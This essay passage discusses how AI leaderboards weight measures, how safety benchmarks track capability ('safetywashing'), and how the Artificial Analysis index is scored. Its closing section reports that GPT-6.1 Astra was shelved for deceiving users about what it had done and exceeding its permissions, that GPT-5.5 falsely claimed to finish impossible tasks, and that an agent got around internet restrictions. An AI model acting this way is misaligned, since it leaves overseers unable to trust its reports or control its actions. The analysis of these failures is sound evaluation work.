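The right weights may depend on the user. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue this using the economic idea of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product. Most leaderboards they examined ranked models by accuracy and ignored size, speed and energy use. The top-ranked model could therefore be useless to someone who couldn't afford to run it.

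Leaderboards can also discourage useful work. Suppose a simple method gets 78% on a task, a better one 81%, and a very large model 92%. A small, cheap model that gets 85% might be what many people need, but it wouldn't top the leaderboard.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require figures on drawbacks such as delay, as well as on accuracy. Users could then choose how to weight these figures in an average and filter out models that fail their minimum requirements. For a group with similar needs, leaderboard designers could estimate the weights by asking, for example, how much people would pay to cut a delay from 200 milliseconds to 100.

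It could also infer the weights from the models people choose, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that companies seldom publish usage data and that people often choose without full information. Since people also tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them, weights inferred from their choices would reward flattery.

User-chosen weights also leave out the interests of everyone except the user. A fraudster writing fake bank emails would give refusals a negative weight. This is a good reason for someone other than the user to set at least some of the floors.

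### When another measure adds information

An additional measure is worth having if it could change someone's choice. It can't do this if the existing measures already predict its results. But being unpredictable isn't enough, since a random number is unpredictable too.

Suppose an honesty test has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and two runs of the test have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. Capability then accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in scores, and noise accounts for another 30%. That leaves only 6% for honesty or anything else, so nearly everything the test measures reliably is capability.

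In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of redundancy in tests of AI safety. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on the first principal component of 12 capability tests. This component captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, after arranging the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

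| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

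The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were no more distinct from capability than another capability test. A developer could raise these scores by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not the developer intends to mislead anyone.

Even a measure of calibration can have this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model assigns and the actual outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90% confidence to its answers scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from accuracy. On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a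 measure of calibration error alone.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation only weakens the claim that the developer did something to improve truthfulness beyond making the model more capable.

Ren and colleagues also describe the results for MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy as low correlations, which is misleading. The correlation between capability and the sycophancy score is −66.8%, which is as strong as one of 66.8%, so capability predicts sycophancy slightly better than it predicts a model's Arena rating (62.1%). The sycophancy score is still worth reporting separately because it gets worse as capability improves, and a combined score would hide that.

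The evidence is also old and covers a very wide range of models. Llama-3 70B has 140 times as many weights as the smallest Qwen model in the study, and over such a range almost everything improves with capability. The same tests might be less redundant among leading models of similar capability. The figures are rough because they come from 26 models at most, and the one for Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety tests report their correlation with capability, which would help keep this evidence current.

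The MASK benchmark, released the following year, is a good example of a measure that adds information, because models' honesty on it didn't improve with scale as their accuracy did.

### An index in practice

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average, but some of its tests give no credit for work that misses minimum requirements. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. In FrontierCode 2.0, where models change real software projects, work that fails any essential check scores zero. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. The best score Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on GDP.pdf in September was 33.2%, by GPT-6 Astra. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a model that met each one 95% of the time,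 independently of the others, would pass about half the tasks.

These floors apply to single tasks, and averaging weakens their effect on the index. AutomationBench-AA gives a model zero on any task where it breaks a condition, but the benchmark has a weight of only 5%. A model that broke a condition on a tenth of the tasks would lose at most half a point on the index, which it could make up by writing slightly better code.

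Honesty has little direct influence on the index either. The closest measure is the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which also has a weight of 5%. If a model went from making up an answer to every question it couldn't answer to never making one up, it would gain 5 points.

The formula can even give better answers a lower total. AA-Omniscience contributes 10 times accuracy plus 5 times one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 68 questions in a hundred right, gets 22 wrong and leaves 10 unanswered, which is roughly how Claude Fable 5.1 did. It scores 6.8 + 5 × (1 − 22/32), or 8.36 points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had left unanswered, it scores 6.9 + 5 × (1 − 22/31), or 8.35, because the same 22 mistakes are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. The drop is tiny, but a Pareto improvement should never lower a score.

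Changes to the index have had much larger effects. Under version 3.0, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the lead with 73 points, according to Aigazine. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, which dropped three well-known tests. VentureBeat attributed the overhaul to tests becoming obsolete almost as fast as models improved. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 then led with 51 points. Claude Fable 5 with its fallback scored 64.9 when it came out in June, 60 a week later under version 4.1, and 50 in September under version 4.3.

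The order of the models can be more stable than their scores. Claude Opus 5 was one point ahead of Fable 5 under both version 4.1 and version 4.3, although both scores fell by 10 points between the two versions. But a chart that joined scores from different versions would make models look as if they were getting worse. Raschka avoids this by keeping the scores from each version separate, but this means a new version starts with little history. In early November, only 15 of the 110 models in his gallery had a total under version 5.0.

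The weights have changed too. The "general" category made up 25% of the index in January, 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% again in October. Artificial Analysis had reasons for its changes, such as replacing tests that had become too easy and using more private questions, and it publishes them all. The changes still show how much the total depends on judgement. In December 2026 it introduced a separate Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A buyer can therefore see a model's safety without working out how much it contributed to a total.

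HELM had already taken this approach further, with separate rankings for accuracy, fairness and robustness. But within each ranking, it combined the tasks by win rate. A model's win rate can fall because stronger models were added, so it is a poor measure of progress over time. Reporting many measures helps a buyer compare today's models, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to combine tasks within each measure.

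### A floor at work

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

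Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to ease off when a task becomes difficult. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done. The improvement and the shortfall may be connected, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

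This looks like a floor, because greater persistence didn't make up for the failures, as it might have in an average. But Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which sounds more like weighing one quality against another. A weighted average with a heavy penalty for deception could have led to the same decision, so one case can't show which rule OpenAI used. OpenAI also made the decision under unusual pressure, days after pausing training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its internet restrictions.

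OpenAI seems willing to release a model that is less honest in some respect than its predecessor. It released GPT-5.5 in April, although that model falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task far more often than GPT-5.4 had. That was a narrow test, and GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to work with much less supervision, so a stricter standard for Astra would make sense. But the press reports give no figure for the standard or for how far Astra fell short of it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next model.

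OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among those that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work. If OpenAI published both models' results on permissions and disclosure, along with the standard it applied to each, outsiders could check whether the later model had improved enough or the standard had changed.
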